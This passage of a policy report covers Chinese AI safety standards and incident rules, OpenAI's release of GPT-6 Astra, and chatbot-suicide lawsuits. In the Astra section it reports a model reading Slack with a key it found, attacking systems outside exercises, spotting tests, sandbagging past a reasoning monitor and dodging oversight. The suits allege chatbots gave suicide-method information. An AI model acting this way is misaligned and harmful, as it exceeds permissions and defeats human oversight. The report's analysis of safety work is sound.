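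The refusal tests are more political. The questions a model must refuse only have to cover the "core values" and discrimination groups. The questions it must answer have to cover 13 subjects, nine of which concern China, including its political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot silent about China, and the chatbot's answers on these subjects also have to be acceptable.

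The more serious weakness is that the 31 risks covered by the tests do not explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, malware, or an AI system that escapes human control. Testers could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or danger to health, but they don't have to. In 2024, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that could deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The 2025 standard omits that instruction.

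Other Chinese bodies do work on these dangers. Zhang and colleagues report that the committee's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models and rated two high risk, partly because of how often amateurs could obtain complete attack code. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't published the results. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results from their risk evaluations.

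The objection fits the refusal tests much better than the standard as a whole, most of which deals with risks that an Italian regulator would recognise. Zhang and colleagues propose that the CAC make approval depend on tests for dangerous capabilities and a written safety framework from the developer. This would supplement the compulsory questions with tests closer to those that American developers largely design for themselves.

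### The emergency guide

Chinese leaders have begun to treat AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the standards committee published a nonbinding guide to emergency response for generative AI services to help companies carry out the Interim Measures.

According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide's ten incident categories come from an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023. They are malicious programs, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure, and everything else. Using an existing list lets a company's security team keep its procedures, but an AI failure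 with no attacker and no broken equipment, like the wrong doses, has no obvious place on that list.

Each incident also gets one of four grades, which are particularly major (Level 1), major (Level 2), relatively major (Level 3) and general (Level 4). The grade depends partly on how important the affected service and data are and how serious the business losses are, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). A company should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and can report Level 4 incidents routinely.

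Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises the steps. At Osprey, they would look like this:

1. **Preparation.** Osprey writes a plan for each category and grade, appoints a response team, trains it and runs drills. It also keeps its keyword lists up to date and strengthens its defences against attack.
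2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Osprey decides what to watch, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts. The guide recommends real-time monitoring of both what users type and what Pip answers.
3. **Response.** The team grades the incident, starts the right plan, investigates, deals with the problem and restores the service. It tests Pip before putting it back into normal use.
4. **Review.** Osprey evaluates how the team did, records what it learned and runs new exercises.

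The research firm Trivium China read the guide differently. Its note, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), puts content control in the headline but acknowledges that the guide also covers risks such as cyberattacks. The headline is too narrow, because a company could use most of these steps unchanged for a data leak or a hacked model.

AI agents pose a harder problem because the organisation running one may have no provider to call. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent. China's national cybersecurity response team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Zhang and colleagues recount that central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and that an industry alliance told users to monitor it and shut it down at the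 first sign of trouble. These measures applied to deployers because only they could turn it off. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports that the standards committee has also published advice for people who deploy agents.

### One hour or four hours

Since 1 November 2025, a separate set of rules has imposed fixed deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that the rules apply to all network operators in China, including foreign ones. They cover incidents that are at least "relatively major", such as a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information.

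Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and major banks, have one hour to report an incident to the department responsible for them and to the police. Everyone else has four hours to report to the CAC's provincial office, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). If an incident is "major" or worse, the provincial office must tell the national CAC within one hour. For critical infrastructure, the responsible department has 30 minutes.

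Suppose Osprey discovers at 9:00 that a fault has exposed the names and chats of 1.2 million people in China. It has until 13:00 to report, and must send a full account later. The rules don't state when the four hours start, but Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) says they probably run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, as the GDPR's deadline does.

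China's four-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than the GDPR's 72 hours, but its threshold for reporting is much higher. The ChatGPT leak affected about 440 people in Italy, far fewer than the million people in the Chinese rules' example. However, China's personal information law has a separate requirement to notify the authorities of leaks.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's bad answers count as a reportable incident. According to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), such an incident can result from a software defect as well as an attack, but it must harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them. Pip's wrong doses harm children without damaging the network, so Osprey's lawyers could reasonably argue that the four-hour deadline doesn't apply, even though this incident might be more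 dangerous than many data leaks.

### Fines and other penalties

The Cybersecurity Law, amended with effect from 1 January 2026, provides most of the financial penalties. The Library of Congress (2026) describes the law's new article on AI mainly as a promise of state support for research, algorithms, data and computing power. Zhang and colleagues add that the amendments mention monitoring and assessing AI risks. The higher fines elsewhere in the law matter more to companies than the AI article does.

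Under the old law, an operator of critical infrastructure that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 1 million yuan, about $143,000. China Daily reports that the fine is now 500,000 to 10 million yuan if the consequences are serious or particularly severe, such as a large data leak or the loss of an important system. If critical infrastructure loses its main functions, the individuals directly responsible can also be fined 200,000 to 1 million yuan. Fines for failing to remove illegal content have also risen, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). A chatbot company is more likely to face these fines than the ones for critical infrastructure.

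Even the maximum fine of 10 million yuan is less than a tenth of the 15 million euros that Italy tried to collect from OpenAI. A large developer has more to fear from a suspension than from a fine. Under the Interim Measures, authorities can warn a provider, order it to correct a problem, and suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious.

Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025) notes that the CAC frequently calls a company in for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* explains that, under the reporting rules, a company that hides an incident or reports it late faces severe penalties if serious harm follows, while one that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may get a lighter penalty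 or none.

Enforcement against AI services has mostly involved removals and short suspensions. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generator for 15 days after it produced banned content. In the first phase of a national campaign in spring 2025, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The campaign's targets included companies that had offered AI services to the public without filing.

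## The release of GPT-6 Astra: safety tests under a company's own rules

China's standards committee tells developers how many questions to ask a model and how many it may get wrong. No American authority does this, so OpenAI relied on its own tests and limits when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under that framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. It released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day as the model, describes the tests and the reasons for releasing it.

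### Where company safety frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to publish what the models could and couldn't do. The commitments didn't specify which test results should stop a release.

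Anthropic tried to fill that gap in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, agreed to publish similar frameworks. Under these commitments, which were also voluntary, each company would define for itself the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

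### What OpenAI's framework required

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests for three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm, and each has two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
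|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice real help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
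| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a skilled engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

For biology and cybersecurity, a High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and strong security to stop anyone stealing it. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In 2025 the company had not yet specified those safeguards. It wrote that it would halt further development until it had, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

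The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and doesn't have to wait for the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

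OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The company's usage rules cover it instead. OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority and put the effort into continuous red-teaming. That seems a mistake, since only a drill shows whether staff can shut a model down at night.

Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

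In its review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch found the second version clearly better than the first but criticized OpenAI for not stating how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

### From the warning to the release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

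OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, added that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

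In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its own rule. It did stop some work, which was a real sacrifice, but smaller training runs continued throughout August, and the 2025 text describes a fuller halt. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and the company may have done that internally. In public, it described the safeguards it had chosen for Astra but gave no standard that others could check them against. The update it had expected to make first was still in progress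 on 18 August, when the model already existed.

It's also unclear who was doing the preparedness work that summer. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Tests of hacking ability

OpenAI first ran Astra on a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and Astra got full marks. OpenAI distrusted the result because Astra's training data probably included many of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from its training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found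 two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the most important test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools. They supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also succeeded against a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the companies concerned and withheld the product names.

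Irregular, a security company, separately tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% for Astra and 14% for Sol on the easy challenges, and 39% and 17% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

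That last result weakens the case for the Critical rating, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had described attacks on two. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that two isn't many and that an outside tester had found none. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, even though it meant more delay and expense.

### Tests in biology and AI research

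OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry. It used four tests of whether a model could help someone with laboratory work, and based most of the thresholds on experts who scored near the top of their group. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers its score, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
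|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions about problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions about errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions about practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions about errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. The adjustment is sensible because somebody may find a way around the refusals.

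Four harder tests measured whether Astra had Critical ability, mostly by having it predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. In one test, on how bat coronaviruses enter cells, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledged that the thresholds were difficult to set. It set those for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the numbers as it learns more.

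OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a label the testers had left in the software. On AI self-improvement, Astra scored 78% on a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. That score was below the company's threshold for High.

### Whether Astra stays within its limits

The Hugging Face intrusion had shown that a model that can break into computers is dangerous even without a malicious user, so OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack things it had no permission to attack. It gave the model extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a poorly protected system outside the exercise that held the answer. Sol went after that system in 55% of attempts, and Astra never did.

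OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its engineers and had each model take the next step in a simulated workspace. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, an engineer asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

These results are encouraging, but Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed such signs and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This gives some reassurance, but a model may suspect a test without writing that in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and saw signs of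 awareness in up to half of its samples, so it concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a test without failures doesn't prove a model is reliable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a worse result. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI couldn't tell how much that affected its behaviour. Both AISI's bad results and OpenAI's good ones are therefore weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in real use.

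To its credit, OpenAI printed these findings in its card, but the card's summary of them didn't compare Astra with earlier models on this test. AISI published that comparison on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, and it showed that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Anyone who read only the card would have thought the opposite, because one of its main claims is that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

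### A model that is harder to monitor

Before it answers, Astra writes out its reasoning in a text called a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitoring programs check for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought reveal less than Sol's, mainly because they are shorter, and that Astra can control what it writes in them. When told to reason under odd constraints, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra did so in 61% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16% for Sol.

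The most worrying experiment tested sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

Astra did this on instruction, and OpenAI found no sign that it can hide long, complicated reasoning inside innocent text. A monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning is much better at catching sabotage. Still, all the capability tests depend on the model trying. This doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. It could affect the biology results, where OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra had not reached Critical.

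### Why OpenAI released it

The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. The public version of the argument covers the dangers of people misusing Astra and of Astra acting on its own.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of difficult cyber prompts, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers scan conversations and block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then addressed.

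OpenAI also limited who could use the model's strongest capabilities. Vetted security workers can apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue, which lets them use Astra to write a working attack that proves a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of such requests with this access and 2.4% without it.

OpenAI relied mainly on the alignment results to address the risk of misconduct by Astra itself, with monitoring as a second layer. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. Because it runs alongside the model, harm can occur before it steps in, as OpenAI acknowledged.

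OpenAI makes a fairly strong case that its safeguards limit misuse, but a weaker one that Astra itself will behave safely. It accepted that monitoring had become less reliable but argued that the model was better behaved. Much of the evidence for this came from tests that Astra could sometimes recognise as tests. The full safeguards report might settle some of these doubts, but OpenAI keeps it private, partly because the details would help attackers.

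### What the UK institute found in December

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported new results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated company network for practising attacks, and this one was well protected, with no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over without help in every run they completed, while Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

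The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore measures Astra's capabilities but doesn't show what a member of the public could make it do. AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result, which came three months after the release, also partly answers the doubt raised by Irregular's tests.

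### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It argued that pausing while less careful rivals continued might make the world less safe. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections.

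The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. That August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's first argument is serious, and OpenAI's clause about rivals depends on similar reasoning. But everybody knew in 2023 that competitors might not stop. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to change it. Osprey, the invented developer, could promise in January to stop if a model reached a certain test score, see in May that its next model will reach it, and publish a new policy in June. It would have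 broken no promise, provided it was open about the change.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors had little time with Astra before its release. Apollo had three days with the model and could read its reasoning for only two of them. AISI couldn't finish some of its planned tests of how easy Astra is to monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let assessors work inside their companies for longer.

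Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described its version in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire take part. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

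Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. METR is in a weaker position, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR depends on an invitation. Its right to publish still matters a great deal. In October METR reported on three weeks of testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended it to all reinforcement learning runs of models at least as capable as Astra.

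### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke company policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

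The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't show who is right. Both sides may be partly correct, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern. Either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before telling an assessor something awkward. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with the assessors it invites in.

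### The case for and against self-regulation

The best argument for leaving safety tests to developers is that they know their models best and can act quickly. When OpenAI saw that Astra had probably memorised parts of a public test, it built a new one from flaws less than three months old. China's standards committee took about 21 months to turn its 2024 document into a national standard, and neither version sets a test for malware. OpenAI also had resources that no regulator had, including access to the model's full reasoning and enough computing power to attack its own safeguards for an estimated 200,000 processor-hours.

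On the capability tests, OpenAI gave Astra the rating that would cause the company the most trouble, and a government institute later agreed. That makes the usual objection, that the company both sets and grades its own tests, weaker here than one might expect. OpenAI did write the thresholds, choose the tests, retire some of them and appoint the people who judged the results, and it loses money for every week that it holds back a finished model.

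The objection is much stronger against the next decision, which was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had no published standard for that at the Critical level, was rewriting the framework at the time, and has kept the most complete version of its argument secret. State laws now require large developers to publish their frameworks, but a published framework can still let the company decide what "sufficiently" means. A regulator could improve on this without designing better hacking tests than OpenAI's. It could leave the testing to the company, read the full safeguards report and decide for itself whether the release should go ahead.

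## Chatbot users in danger: crisis protocols, police referrals and lawsuits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people. Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of individual users, under American liability law that is much older than AI. Two suits over the suicides of teenage boys, Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, introduced many of the arguments that later plaintiffs have used.

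### The case against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app that offers chats with invented characters. Italy's privacy regulator fined its owner, Character Technologies, in July 2026. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023. This account follows the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. At that stage of the lawsuit, the judge had to treat the allegations made by Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, as true.

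Sewell spoke mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few affectionate messages with the character, and died by suicide.

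Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She complained about what the characters had told her son and about the app's design. The app did not check users' ages, let them exclude indecent content or give them a way to report trouble. The characters imitated human hesitation, and many insisted that they were real people. Some claimed to be licensed therapists.

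The company's main defence was free speech. According to AEI, a think tank, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that its users have a constitutional right to receive what the characters say. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

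*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. That seems harsh, since the discussion takes up about eight of the order's 49 pages, though the judge left the hardest question for later.

Most of Garcia's claims survived, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself. Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and computing services tailored to Character's needs, which could make it liable as a component maker. Osprey, the fictional developer, could face the same argument if its engineers helped the pharmacy chain Greenway build an assistant that turned out to be dangerous.

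Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide before it went to trial. In January 2026 the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

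Because the case settled, its main legal result is the May 2025 order, which decided only that the claims could go ahead. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits might eventually destroy the AI industry, but the settlement left both predictions untested.

### The case against OpenAI

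Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to help with a suicide note.

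The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's software detected the danger. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16. The software never ended a conversation, although it refused his request for a picture of a famous person. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, got a self-harm score of 0%.

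Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's written rules for its models. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users who brought up self-harm a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section on taking extra care. It still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and to offer crisis resources where appropriate.

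OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it stated that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that he had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18.

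The earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused the death, but they don't settle the question, because the family argues only that the design was a substantial factor. The hundred referrals are a weaker defence, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still answer questions it should have refused.

Besides damages, the Raines want a court to order age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide, with quarterly audits by an independent monitor, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents. The lawyers object that parents have to find the controls and switch them on.

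Ending the conversation may not be the right remedy, because a user who has just confided in a chatbot could take it as another rejection. The complaint itself cites clinicians who recommended a milder response, in which the chatbot immediately says that it is not human and can't give the support needed, and provides the number of the American crisis line, 988. Refusing to discuss methods is a much easier decision, and a chatbot can do that while still talking to the user.

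The Raines' allegations remain unproven, and many more plaintiffs have sued since. In June 2026 a mother blamed ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI that used the same outside lawyers and shared long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

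### Why it matters whether a chatbot is a product

American law makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes even if the manufacturer was careful. This rule, called strict liability, generally doesn't apply to services, so someone harmed by an accountant's bad advice has to prove that the accountant was careless. If a chatbot is a product, its developer has a duty to make the design safe and to warn of its dangers, but if it is a service, a family that sues has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

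| Claim | What the family must prove | How it could apply to Osprey's chatbot, Pip |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design, strict liability | The design was unsafe and caused the harm | Pip recognises a suicidal user and still discusses methods |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Osprey knows that Pip's safeguards weaken in long chats but doesn't tell parents |
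| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the harm | Osprey skips a test that a careful developer would have run |

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. It fails the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, and the parties usually argue about whether a safer design was available. The Raines rely on both tests, and they point to ChatGPT's old refusal rule as proof that OpenAI had a safer design and gave it up.

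Character Technologies argued that its app was software, not a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts. Older product liability cases mostly involve things like cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, so the publisher of a violent game is not strictly liable for its story. But in 2022 a Florida court found that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where an injured person blamed the app's design for distracting a driver.

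The Garcia judge followed that distinction. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, her test treats the app as a product as long as the defect comes from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it. The lack of age checks and reporting tools is clearly a matter of design.

The test is hard to apply when the harm comes from what a chatbot writes. Osprey chooses how to train Pip, and that training makes Pip warm, flattering or cautious in millions of conversations that nobody at Osprey has read, whereas a novelist chooses each sentence. A habit of agreeing with users is part of both the design and the words. This is why the Raines' lawyers put so much weight on OpenAI's written instructions, which are decisions that people made about the product.

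A negligence claim avoids the product question but requires that the company owed the user a duty. In Florida, nobody ordinarily has a duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken that person into custody, as a hospital does. The judge found no support for extending this custody exception to an app. She relied instead on a broader principle that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions, and Osprey clearly controls Pip.

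### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled through legislation much of what American judges are deciding case by case. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 law still covers earlier products.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The software's developer counts as the manufacturer. The rules don't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability.

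The developer remains responsible after release for the parts of the product it still controls, so it can be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to learn after release and the needs of its intended users.

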